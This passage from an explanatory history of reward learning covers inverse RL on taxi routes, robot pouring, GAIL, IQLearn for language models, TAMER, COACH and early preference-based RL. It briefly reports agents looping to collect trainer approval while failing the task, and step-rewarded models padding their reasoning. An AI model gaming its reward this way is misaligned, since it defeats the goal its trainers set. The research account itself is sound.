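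The team used GPS devices to record 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, collecting over 100,000 miles of driving in more than 3,000 hours. The states of the MDP were more than 300,000 stretches of road, and the actions were over 900,000 possible moves between them. The reward had 22 features, covering the type of road, its speed, the number of lanes and the kinds of turn. The team discarded trips that were too short, noisy or circular, trained on 20% of the rest and tested on the other 7,403. Each method had to predict a trip's route given its start and destination.

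| Method | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Max-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| One action at a time, most probable route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| One action at a time, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy was significantly better than all the others, but it led the best alternative by only about one percentage point of distance. Most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning the drivers' costs and allowing for mistakes, which the one-action models also did. The maximum-entropy formula had a clearer advantage in estimating probabilities, giving the routes drivers took nearly three times as much probability, on a geometric average, as the one-action model did.

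*Navigate Like a Cabbie* added the time of day, traffic reports and a separate cost for each stretch of road, and trained the model on 80% of the trips. The model matched 82.6% of the distance, compared with 72.5% for the fastest route. It also predicted 93.2% of turns at junctions, compared with 86.2% for the best model based on how often drivers had made each turn. Giving a model of that kind the destination made it less accurate. Its accuracy fell from 85.8% to 59.3% as the researchers divided the map into more possible destinations, because it had seen too few trips to each one.

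A cost for each kind of road avoids this problem, since it applies even to streets that no driver in the data had used. This supports Ng and Russell's claim that a reward is a compact and transferable description of a task. The model's advantage was smaller when the destination was unknown and had to be guessed. After 10% of the trip, its guess was off by 6.7 kilometres on average, and the best alternative's by 7.7. The alternative was slightly better at 60% and 80% of the route, but the model was ahead again at 90%.

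The taxi study counts against the inertness view, because it used IRL to predict human behaviour across a city without a deep network. Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on recorded trips but did not build the navigation device they had in mind. Researchers later applied IRL to the same problem on a far larger scale in Google Maps.

But road networks are unusually well suited to IRL. The map already contained useful features and showed exactly where each turn led. Recalculating over all the roads each time the weights changed was slow but possible. For a robot arm pouring from a cup, engineers would have had to invent the features, nobody could write down exactly how the contents would move, and planning even one good movement was hard. These three problems kept maximum-entropy IRL from being used on most robots.

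### A robot that pours almonds

In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) tackled all three bottlenecks while keeping the exponential formula. They replaced the weighted sum of features with a small neural network that computes a cost, or negative reward, from measurements such as the position and speed of the robot's gripper. The exponent changes from θ·f(ζ) to −c(ζ), where c(ζ) is the total cost.

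The remaining difficulty is Z, which adds up exp(−c(ζ)) over every possible movement. Guided cost learning estimates it from M movements that the robot has tried:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(−c(ζⱼ)) / q(ζⱼ),

where q(ζⱼ) is the probability density with which the robot's controller produces movement ζⱼ. Dividing by q corrects for the choice of samples. If the controller produces one movement ten times as readily as another, each sample of it counts a tenth as much. The robot's own trials show how objects respond, so the method does not need a model of them in advance.

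Random movements make poor samples because nearly all of them have a high cost and contribute almost nothing to Z. Finn and colleagues therefore improved the controller and the cost together. The robot tries a few movements, and the algorithm adjusts the cost to make the demonstrations more probable, then shifts the controller slightly towards lower-cost movements. Earlier methods solved a full planning problem before each change to the reward, whereas this one changes the cost during a single run of reinforcement learning.

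Finn and colleagues tested guided cost learning on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, after guiding its arm through each of two tasks 25 to 30 times. In one task, the robot had to put a plate gently into a dish rack. A hand-written cost function had made it move so aggressively that it cracked a plate. With guided cost learning the robot succeeded every time, while an earlier sampling method with the same kind of neural network never did. In the other task, the robot poured almonds into a cup that it had to find with a camera. It succeeded 84.7% of the time, compared with 10% for the earlier method. When the researchers replaced the neural network with a simpler cost function, the robot never succeeded, which is direct evidence that the learned features mattered.

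The researchers still supplied some of the knowledge themselves. They added penalties that favoured costs that change smoothly and fall steadily during a demonstration, assuming that the demonstrator always gets closer to the goal. The camera features came from a separately trained network, and an attempt to learn the cost directly from pixels failed.

The learned cost also transferred less well than Ng and Russell might have hoped. A new controller trained for the pouring task using only the finished cost succeeded 34% of the time. Finn and colleagues concluded that for difficult tasks one can keep the policy and discard the cost function. Doing so gives up the original reason for inferring a reward, which was to describe the goal in a way that remains useful beyond one policy.

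### When the reward becomes a means to an end

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) proved that finding a reward by maximum-entropy IRL and then optimising it amounts to finding a policy that takes the same actions in the same states as often as the expert does. An algorithm meant only to imitate the expert can therefore aim for that match directly, without recovering a reward. Their proof uses a later version of the maximum-entropy theory that handles uncertain outcomes properly.

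Their method, usually shortened to GAIL, trains two neural networks. The discriminator D estimates the probability that a given state and action came from the learner and not the expert. The policy then treats log D as a cost, which is lowest where the behaviour looks most like the expert's. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Let the current policy act and record what it does.
2. Adjust the discriminator to get better at telling these records from the expert's.
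3. Adjust the policy slightly to lower its total cost.

If the learner takes an action in some state three times as often as the expert, an ideal discriminator gives D = 3/4 and the cost is log 0.75, or −0.29. If the learner takes an action a third as often as the expert, D = 1/4 and the cost is −1.39, and this lower cost shifts the policy towards that action. The weights in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm had also been used to distinguish the learner from the expert, but only through features that someone had listed.

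When the learner in GAIL matches the expert exactly, an ideal discriminator D outputs 1/2 everywhere. Every action then receives the same reward, so the discriminator contains no information about the task. GAIL's reward guides the learner during training, but it leaves no goal to inspect or reuse at the end.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using programs trained on the true reward as experts. The hardest task was teaching a humanoid to move using 376 measurements and 17 controls. Given 80 short demonstrations, GAIL scored about 10,200, slightly more than the expert's 9,575. Direct imitation scored 1,400 with the same data and 5,700 with three times as much. A version of Abbeel and Ng's feature matching scored 5,100, although it had the same kind of neural-network policy and the same amount of practice. It did worse than GAIL here mainly because it was restricted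 to weighted sums of features. On a task with a four-legged ant, feature matching did worse than random actions.

Direct imitation was better on a simple reaching task, where it needed fewer demonstrations. GAIL also needed a lot of practice, about 75 million time steps for the humanoid. It took roughly as much practice as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward, which is feasible in a simulator but not on a real robot.

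Guided cost learning and GAIL are good evidence for the ideas-first view, because both build on maximum-entropy IRL and keep much of its mathematics. But besides faster computers, both needed reinforcement learning methods from 2014 and 2015 that limit how much a policy changes in each update. GAIL also trains two networks against each other, an idea from a 2014 method for generating images.

### Fine-tuning with a look ahead

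Supervised fine-tuning teaches a language model to copy one word at a time. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether IRL can make better use of the same demonstrations. Their main method is a version of inverse soft Q-learning, or IQLearn. For each demonstrated word aₜ, following the text sₜ, it minimises

−log π(aₜ | sₜ) + λ( V(sₜ) + log π(aₜ | sₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁) )².

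The first term is ordinary fine-tuning, and it is the only term left when λ is zero. The second term links the value V of the text so far to its value after the next word is added, so the model takes later words into account when it learns earlier ones. The expression in brackets has the same form as the earlier formula for every reward that fits a noisy expert, with V in place of ν. Squaring it favours small rewards, much as Ng and Russell's λ did in 2000.

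IQLearn needs no extra network for V. A language model gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the scores' overall level has no effect on ordinary fine-tuning. IQLearn treats the scores as Q-values and uses their overall level to represent V, the value of the text so far.

Wulfmeier and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this on T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters and on PaLM 2 Gecko. The tasks were summarising, school mathematics and translation. They report small but consistent gains in performance over ordinary fine-tuning, and larger gains in the variety of the answers. On the English-to-German test set, IQLearn scored 34.6 and ordinary fine-tuning 32.3 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, out of 100. The IQLearn score used the λ that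 had done best on separate development data. The gains were greater when the training set was small or the answers were long. Variety could help later training on human preferences, since people need different answers to compare, but Wulfmeier and colleagues did not test this.

The method needs fairly little computation because it uses only the existing demonstrations. On the largest T5 model, each training step took about 31% longer than ordinary fine-tuning. GAIL took roughly three times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, including the time to generate text, and was much harder to keep stable. Because a language model can end its answer at any point, negative rewards from the discriminator could teach it to stop at once, while positive rewards often led it to write until it reached the maximum length. Models rewarded for each step of reasoning had padded their solutions for much the same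 reason.

Letting the model practise on its own text added variety but hardly improved its performance. In robotics, practice is valuable because a learner that drifts off course can learn how to return. A language model normally only adds words, so it cannot return to the text it had before a bad one. Wulfmeier and colleagues reproduced this difference in a toy problem, where practice raised the success rate by more than 11% when the agent could return from a mistake but made little difference when it could not. They cite SequenceMatch, an earlier method that lets a language model delete a word, as one way to recover this benefit.

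Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, IQLearn also produces a reward for scoring new answers. Wulfmeier and colleagues compared these rewards with standard measures of quality, using a rank correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Even with some training on the model's own text, which proved important for consistent results, the correlation was between 0.41 and 0.65 for summaries, 0.43 for translation and only 0.17 for correctness in mathematics. For ordinary fine-tuning, the correlations were all close to zero. The demonstrations therefore contain some usable information about quality, but a reward with a correlation of 0.17 would be a poor measure of mathematical correctness.

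Researchers continued to develop IRL for language models in 2025, for example in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (2025). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews language-model alignment in general as a form of IRL. Wulfmeier and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for learning from demonstrations, and distinguish it from RLHF, which learns from comparisons. Their experiments show that a leading developer has tested IRL in this narrower sense on its own models. They do not report its use in any released model, and in 2024 they described next-word training as the dominant way to imitate human text, because it is simple and works at large scale.

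## Learning from a trainer's ratings: TAMER, 2009

TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") is a method for teaching an agent through approval and disapproval. A person watches the agent and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The agent learns to predict these signals, then takes the action it predicts will be rated highest. Knox and Stone introduced the method in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), and both later worked on the 2021 study of self-driving rewards.

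TAMER only requires a trainer who can judge the task, whereas learning from demonstrations requires someone who can do it. Not everyone is an expert, but "everyone's a critic", as Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) write in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*.

### Cobot and the users who stopped clapping

The obvious way to use a person's ratings is to give them to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm as its reward. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, tried this in 2000 with a program of the same name in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two users, changing the subject or starting a word game called a roll call. Users could reward or punish it, and hugs and spanks counted as weaker rewards and punishments. Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of the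 users in the room.

In five months, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users. The most dedicated trainer, "User M", gave 594 of them, and Cobot learned to choose roll calls for that user with probability 0.99. Most users gave too little feedback for Cobot to learn much.

Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, even from User M, whose tastes it had learned almost perfectly. Isbell and colleagues suggest that people got bored with actions they had once enjoyed, and that satisfied users saw no need to keep rewarding Cobot. Falling reward ordinarily means that a reinforcement learning agent is getting worse, but here it was partly a sign of success, so average reward was not a reliable measure of Cobot's progress.

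### Predicting the trainer

Knox and Stone separated the person's signals from the reward of the MDP and had the agent learn a model of them, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the signal for taking action a in state s. TAMER repeats the same loop at every time step:

1. Read the trainer's signal h since the previous step.
2. If h is not zero, compare it with the prediction for the previous action and adjust the model to reduce the error.
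3. Observe the new state and predict the signal for every available action.
4. Take the action with the highest prediction.

In both of the paper's experiments the model was a weighted sum of features, Ĥ = w·f, and the adjustment was

w ← w + α(h − w·f)f,

where α is the step size. Suppose that one feature in the game of Tetris counts the new holes left under a piece, the weights start at zero, and α is 0.1. The agent leaves two holes and the trainer presses the key for disapproval, so h = −1. The weight on holes becomes 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = −0.2. The agent now prefers placements that leave fewer holes, even on boards the trainer has never seen.

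TAMER does not update its model when the trainer gives no rating, because the trainer may have looked away or left. This avoids Cobot's difficulty, since a satisfied trainer can stop rating and the agent keeps using the model. If the trainer is attentive, the agent also doesn't need to try actions at random, because each disapproval lowers the predicted rating of one action until a different action has the highest prediction.

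Reaction time complicates step 2. In one experiment the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, and people take at least 200 milliseconds to respond, so the trainer was always rating an action the agent had already finished. Knox and Stone therefore assumed a probability density for the delay and gave each recent step credit equal to the probability that the trainer was responding to it. Suppose every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds is equally likely, and the key press comes just as a step ends. That step gets no credit, the one before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each. The algorithm averages the features of these steps, using the credits as weights, and updates the model as if the trainer had rated the average.

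### Why the agent looks only one step ahead

A TAMER agent maximises the trainer's next rating rather than the sum of all future ratings, so in MDP terms its discount factor γ is zero. Knox, Fasel and Stone justify this with the example of a trainer who disapproves of a checkers move that loses no pieces now but will lead to trouble later. The trainer has already considered the long-run consequences, which is the hard part of reinforcement learning, so the rating is closer to a Q-value than to a reward. The agent can learn to predict these ratings by ordinary supervised learning.

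This was a conjecture in 2009, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, by Knox and Stone, later found evidence that adding up human ratings can be disastrous. In earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers had given more positive reward than negative, including eight whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game. If γ is 1, any loop of behaviour that earns more praise than criticism can trap the agent, much as a programmed bonus trapped the circling bicycle. Even with γ = 0.99, a loop that earns 0.5 per step is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, which may be more than a trainer can offer for reaching the goal.

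Knox and Stone used models that predicted the approval of 19 people as reward functions. Each person had trained agents on mountain car, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. The agents with γ = 1 collected more predicted approval than those with γ = 0, even though they did worse at the task.

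Those 19 people had taught agents that looked one step ahead, and might have rated a more far-sighted agent differently. So Knox and Stone had 42 new trainers teach a simulated robot to cross a small maze, with γ set in advance at one of five values from 0 to 1. Success fell as γ rose. The difference between 0 and 1 was highly significant, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not, so looking a little further ahead may do no harm.

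The loops earn more reward because approval stops once the agent reaches the goal. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, removed that incentive by letting the task continue after the goal. Their algorithm, VI-TAMER, uses the learned model as a reward function and plans for the long run, and they describe it as the first to learn successfully in this way from a human trainer. With larger problems in mind, they also tested an agent that updated its estimates mostly for states near its current one, and there the trainers' generosity caused trouble again.

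### Tetris and the mountain car

In the 2009 paper, nine people trained Tetris agents. They practised for two runs, and the results come from their third. Knox and Stone compared these results with published ones for programs that had learned from the game's score.

| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at peak | Games to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.9 | 65.9 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
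| Policy iteration | About 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Noisy cross-entropy method | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER learned far faster, but the best autonomous program eventually cleared nearly 9,000 times as many lines. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further. TAMER's lead in early games is also a little smaller than it appears in the table, because another version of the relational learner cleared about 42 lines in its third game. Its developers rejected that version because it had lost the skill by the fifth game.

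The results on the mountain car task were closer. Nineteen people trained agents for three runs of 20 attempts each, with the first run for practice. The TAMER agents were compared with two versions of Sarsa, an algorithm related to Q-learning that does well on this task. One version was tuned to do well over 3 attempts and the other over 20. On average, TAMER agents reached the top faster than the 3-attempt version throughout. They were also faster than the 20-attempt version for about the first five attempts, after which the two were level. Agents trained by the five best trainers consistently beat both versions, while those trained by the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-attempt version.

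The four trainers with no background in computer science did at least as well as the other fifteen. This is good evidence that TAMER let people who could not write a reward function train agents, which was one of its purposes. It is weaker evidence that TAMER was useful in practice, because both tasks were standard exercises with known scores, and programs could already learn them without a trainer.

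### Ratings depend on what the learner usually does

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, and chose a learning method that could adapt as the ratings changed. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested that suspicion with a virtual dog that had to walk to a goal without crossing some green squares. Each participant saw the dog behave badly, passably or well for two rounds. In the third round every dog behaved passably, and participants rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50. They praised or criticized the same step depending on what they had come to expect. The average rating was +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been passable and −10.8 if it had been good.

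MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that a rating resembles an advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state. Suppose three actions have values of 0, 5 and 10. If the agent nearly always takes the worst, the middle action has an advantage of about +5. Once the agent has learned to take the best, the middle action has an advantage of about −5, and the best action's own advantage is close to zero. A trainer who rates this way goes quiet when the agent has learned, much as Cobot's users did.

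Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses each rating directly, so any praise makes the action just taken more probable and any criticism makes it less probable. TAMER treats the rating as a target for its predictions, so mild praise can make an action less likely. For example, TAMER might predict 4 for staying still and 3 for moving forward. The agent stays, and the trainer gives a mild reward of 1. With a step size of 0.5, the prediction for staying drops to 2.5, so the agent moves forward next time. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of reversal on a real robot.

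COACH taught the robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes, from camera features the researchers had designed by hand. TAMER learned three of the five and failed at the two that had to be built up from simpler ones. The only trainer was one of the researchers, using strategies that COACH was designed to exploit, so the comparison is little evidence of how well ordinary people could train either algorithm. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) found that COACH can learn poor behaviour even when the ratings really are advantages, and proposed a variant that provably converges.

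COACH dropped TAMER's model of the trainer, the part of TAMER that most resembles current practice. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* classifies TAMER as replacing the task's reward with predicted approval, and COACH as applying the feedback to the policy update itself. Because COACH can't predict the trainer's approval, it stops learning when the trainer leaves.

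### Fifteen minutes of bowling

In 2009, Knox and Stone suggested that a multi-layer neural network could model the trainer, but they used a weighted sum. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), which Stone co-wrote, tried such a network on the Atari game Bowling. The agent's only input was the two latest screen images, or 51,200 numbers. Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, giving roughly 1,000 ratings, and nine trained agents with the original TAMER on the same images.

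The original TAMER learned nothing useful. The average Deep TAMER agent overtook the average trainer's score after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's after 15. Six of the nine trainers ended up with an agent that played better than they did. Two leading deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which learned from the game's score, made no progress in 15 minutes, and earlier work had found that they still failed after 50 to 100 million steps.

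This is close to a direct test of adding a deep network to an old idea, and it supports the inertness view as far as pixels are concerned. But Warnell and colleagues also changed how the method learns. Deep TAMER stores every rating and learns from it repeatedly, whereas TAMER used each one once. It also fits the rating to each recent step separately instead of to their weighted average. Before anyone gave a rating, the researchers had already trained most of the network to compress screens from random play into 100 numbers and reconstruct them, so the ratings only had to train a small network on top. Nobody tested the original method with these additions, or with hand-made features such as the position of the ball.

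The comparison therefore shows that a weighted sum of pixels predicts a bowling trainer's ratings very poorly, as one would expect. TAMER had worked in Tetris because people had supplied the features. Deep learning removed that requirement, but the rest of the method stayed the same. The program still predicted the trainer's approval, allowed for delay in the ratings and chose the action with the highest prediction. This is how an early idea should develop if the ideas-first view is right. Deep TAMER ran on an ordinary laptop, so at least by 2017 the method did not need enormous computers.

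*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) made the same change to COACH, replacing hand-made features with a network that learned from the pixels of the game Minecraft.

### How close TAMER came to a reward model

Lambert counts TAMER among the first papers with an approach similar to modern RLHF. The strongest resemblance is that both train a model to predict human judgment and use its predictions in place of further ratings. A few minutes of ratings can then guide thousands of decisions that nobody rates.

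Like TAMER, RLHF for language models usually doesn't look beyond the current action, even though it uses reinforcement learning. Lambert explains that it usually treats a whole response as one action with one score, after which the episode ends. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) note that in a conversation of several turns, this amounts to setting the discount factor γ to zero between turns, a choice that developers had left unexplained. They argue that if people judge a response by how far it falls short of the best one available, their judgment already covers the long-run consequences, so maximising it one turn at a time is correct. Knox and Stone, who both worked on this paper, had made much the same argument for TAMER 14 years earlier.

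The two methods differ more in how they find a good action. A Tetris piece has a few dozen possible placements, so TAMER can score them all and pick the best. A language model has too many possible responses to score them all, so developers use reinforcement learning to train it to write ones that score well. TAMER had no such step, although VI-TAMER did use planning to maximise the approval predicted by a learned model.

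Reward models also usually learn from comparisons instead of ratings. One weakness of ratings is that the same step can earn +10 or −18 depending on what came before, as with the virtual dog. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method in the TAMER tradition that still collects ratings in real time but converts them into comparisons. It compares moments close together because a trainer's standards may drift over an hour but are unlikely to change much in a few seconds.

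## Learning from comparisons: preference-based reinforcement learning, 2011 to 2012

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) replaces the numerical reward with comparisons. A judge says which of two attempts at a task is better, and the agent learns how to behave from many such answers. A trainer's ratings may drift as the agent improves, but someone comparing two attempts applies the same standard to both. Several groups developed the idea in 2011 and 2012.

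### When an expert can judge but not demonstrate

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag wrote *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) with swarm robotics in mind, where many small, cheap robots do a job together. The engineer knows what the swarm should achieve but not what each robot should do, and so can neither write a reward for a single robot nor demonstrate the task by acting as one. Simulators help less than usual, because the computation they need grows faster than the number of robots and because real robots differ slightly from one another. But the engineer can watch two attempts and say which went better.

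Medicine offers another reason to use comparisons instead of numeric rewards. Researchers who used reinforcement learning to plan cancer treatment assigned a reward of −60 to a patient's death. It would be hard to justify choosing −60 over −50 or −600, but everyone agrees that survival is better than death, and that judgment is enough for a comparison.

A comparison can also show which of two bad attempts came closer to success. A demonstration shows what success looks like, but it is little help in ranking two failures.

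### The Bradley–Terry model

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so a method that learns from comparisons needs some allowance for inconsistency. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard formula in 1952. If two attempts A and B have total rewards R(A) and R(B), the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / ( exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)) ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))) ).

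Suppose A has a total reward of 2 and B has 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, so the judge prefers A with probability 7.39/10.11, or 73%. The model can also predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. A third attempt with a total reward of 0 would lose to B 73% of the time and to A 88% of the time.

The same formula can be used in reverse to estimate the difference in reward from how often judges prefer A. If they prefer A in 73 comparisons out of 100, the best estimate of the difference is 1, and if they prefer it in 90, the estimate is about 2.2. If they always prefer A, the estimate grows without limit, so a program must also penalize large rewards, as Ng and Russell's did.

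A comparison depends only on the difference between the two attempts' total rewards, so adding 10 to both totals doesn't affect it. Comparisons also leave some of the ambiguity of IRL. If two attempts start in the same state and both run to the end of the task, potential-based shaping changes their discounted totals by the same amount, so no number of such comparisons can reveal it.

The formula was nearly sixty years old in 2011, but none of the four methods described below used it.

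### Robots in a maze

Akrour and colleagues' first method repeats four steps:

1. The robot shows the judge a new policy.
2. The judge places it in a ranking of the policies shown so far.
3. A program fits a score that agrees with the ranking.
4. The robot tries out many new policies on its own and picks one with a high score to show next.

The score needs features, and the engineer of a swarm has no good list of them. So the robot builds its own from the readings of its sensors and motors. Whenever a reading differs by more than a set amount from all earlier types of reading, it becomes a new type. The program then describes a policy by μ, the share of time the robot spends in each type of situation, and scores it with a weighted sum, w·μ. For every pair in the ranking, the weights should satisfy

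w·μ(better) ≥ w·μ(worse) + 1 − ξ,

where ξ allows for exceptions at a cost. Kolter and colleagues had used the same kind of constraint to teach LittleDog where to put its feet, but with terrain features that people had designed.

A situation the robot has never encountered has a weight of zero, so the score alone does not reward exploration. Akrour and colleagues added a bonus for policies that visit different situations from those already shown. The bonus grows when a new policy is the best so far and shrinks after a series of failures.

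They tested the method in a simulator, mainly on a robot that had to cross a maze. Its eight infrared sensors had a range of 6 centimetres, so it couldn't tell apart places far from a wall. Its policy was a small neural network with 121 weights. The robot reached the goal after the judge had seen 39 policies on average, compared with 140 for a version that asked the judge about every candidate instead of learning a score. In another test, two robots with the same policy had to explore an arena while staying close together, and the learned score reduced the number of policies shown by a factor of about ten.

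The features were essential. When the program scored the 121 network weights directly, it did no better in the maze than the version with no learned score, because a tiny change in a weight can send a robot left instead of right. On a much easier task, a grid of 16 squares, the method needed about 30 policies to find a perfect one, while a search that looked for new behaviour without using the judge needed about 20.

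These figures understate the work the method required. Placing a policy in a long ranking takes more than one comparison. The robot also tried 70 candidates before each choice in the maze, so it made well over 2,000 runs that the judge never saw. That many runs is easy in a simulator but slow on the real swarms the method was meant for.

### Choosing the next question

The next version, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), was designed to reduce the judge's workload. The judge only had to say whether each new run was better than the best one so far, and the algorithm chose each new run to make that answer as useful as possible.

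Many different sets of weights w usually agree with all the answers so far. For each possible new run u, the ideal criterion is the average, over all these weights, of the better of two scores:

E[ max( w·u, w·u_best ) ].

Suppose two sets of weights are equally plausible, and the best run so far scores 5 under both. One candidate scores 6 under both. Another scores 9 under the first set and 0 under the second, for an average of 4.5. The robot should still show the judge the second candidate, because if the judge dislikes it, the robot keeps its old run. The criterion therefore gives that candidate (9 + 5)/2 = 7, compared with 6 for the first.

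Calculating this average exactly is infeasible when there are many features. APRIL uses only two sets of weights for each candidate, one fitted as if the judge had preferred the new run and the other as if the judge had preferred the old one. It counts each case in proportion to a rough estimate of its probability.

Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on mountain car and on a simulated cancer patient who receives a monthly drug dose for a year. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but is more toxic. The policies were neural networks with 37 and 397 weights. Akrour and colleagues compared APRIL with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which received an expert's demonstration. That algorithm found the best policy in its second round on the cancer task and after an average of seven rounds on mountain car. APRIL caught up with it after 15 comparisons on both tasks.

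Fifteen yes-or-no answers are very little information to use in place of an expert demonstration. But the demonstration was less useful than usual here, because IRL had to use the automatically built features. Akrour and colleagues attribute IRL's slower progress on mountain car to the lack of expert-designed features.

### Short clips and a hidden policy

Watching two complete runs can take a long time, and a judge may forget how the first one began. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli instead showed the judge two short clips that started in the same state.

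They did not learn a score at all. They assumed that the judge has some target policy in mind and prefers the clip that looks more like it. Let d₁ and d₂ be the expected distances between each clip and what the target policy would have done from the same starting point, adding up the differences in state and action at every step. The probability that the judge prefers the first clip is then

Φ( (d₂ − d₁) / σ ),

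where Φ here is the cumulative normal distribution and σ measures how often the judge makes mistakes. If σ is 1 and the first clip is closer by 1, the judge prefers it 84% of the time. The curve has much the same shape as the Bradley–Terry formula.

Bayes' rule turns the answers into a probability for every possible policy. The program draws samples from this distribution and returns the most probable policy it finds. It can also use the samples to choose questions. In one method, it draws two policies and asks about them if they would behave differently enough from some starting state. In a slower method, it considers many possible questions and picks the one whose answer should change the distribution most.

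The method learned all four of the standard control tasks it was tested on, with policies of between 12 and 100 parameters. On mountain car, the program learned as much from 50 questions chosen by the slower rule as from more than 500 random ones. On the acrobot, a two-part robot that swings itself into a handstand, 25 random questions were enough, so there was little room for improvement. Choosing questions carefully also helped little with balancing a bicycle, in the simulator that Randløv and Alstrøm introduced in 1998. Most positions of the bicycle lead to a fall whatever the rider does, so Wilson and colleagues started every clip close to balance, where even random questions were enough to distinguish good riding from bad.

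Short clips are much easier to judge, but this method needs a simulator that can start from any state and a sensible way to measure the distance between two clips. It also can't improve on the judge's target policy. A clip that did the task better in an unfamiliar way would be far from that policy, so the model predicts that the judge would reject it.

### Ranking actions without a reward

A fourth method compares actions. Cheng introduced it with Johannes Fürnkranz, Eyke Hüllermeier and Sang-Hyeun Park in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011). In 2012 the four placed it in a general framework for reinforcement learning without numerical rewards. One of their examples was chess, where commentators mark moves as good, dubious or losing. These marks rank moves but don't show how much better one is than another.

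To compare two actions in some state, the program tries each one, follows its current policy afterwards, and determines which outcome is better. It repeats this for many states and pairs of actions, then trains a classifier for each pair to predict which of the two is better in a given state. With four actions there are six classifiers. In a new state, each classifier votes for one action, and the program takes the action with the most votes. This policy replaces the old one, and the process starts again.

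An earlier version of this algorithm learned only from states in which one action was clearly better than all the others. With rankings, the program can also learn from a state where two actions are equally good and a third is terrible, because it can still learn to avoid the third. In the mountain car and pole-balancing tasks, with ordinary numerical rewards, the ranking method succeeded about as often with 17 actions as with 3, while the earlier method got worse as the number of actions rose.

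Their test without numerical rewards used a version of the simulated cancer patient, with one of four possible doses chosen each month for six months. A treatment the patient survived ranked above one under which the patient died. If the patient survived under both treatments, one ranked higher only if it did at least as well on both toxicity and tumour size. Otherwise the program treated the two as incomparable. After training on 1,000 simulated patients, the policy was tested on 200 new ones, and fewer of them died than under a random policy or any fixed dose.

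These are weak competitors, and the method needed many comparisons. It made ten for each pair of doses, or 60 for one state of one patient, which no doctor would have time for. The rule for comparing treatments also left out how much toxicity a patient would accept for a smaller tumour, which is the hardest question. The researchers deliberately avoided inventing a number for this trade-off, but a real patient's choices would have contained information about it.

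### Programs in place of people

| Method | What the judge compares | What the program learns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-based policy learning, 2011 | Whole runs, placed in a ranking | A score for runs | Crossed the maze after showing 39 policies |
| APRIL, 2012 | A new run and the best so far | A score for runs | Level with IRL after 15 comparisons |
| Bayesian method, 2012 | Two short clips from the same state | A probability for each policy | 50 chosen questions matched over 500 random ones on mountain car |
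| Action ranking, 2011 and 2012 | The outcomes of two actions in the same state | A ranking of the actions in each state | Fewer simulated deaths than with any fixed dose |

In all of these experiments the judge was a program. On mountain car, for example, APRIL's judge preferred the run that reached the top sooner. The researchers already had a numerical measure of success and used it to generate the comparisons. This made the experiments easy to repeat, and Akrour and colleagues averaged their results over 101 runs. But the experiments show only that the methods can recover a goal someone could have written down, and the reason for using comparisons was that people often can't write down the goal.

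The Bayesian method had an especially easy test because its simulated judge measured the distance to a target policy and made random mistakes, exactly as the learning program assumed. A person might instead be swayed by how a clip ended or get bored after 200 questions.

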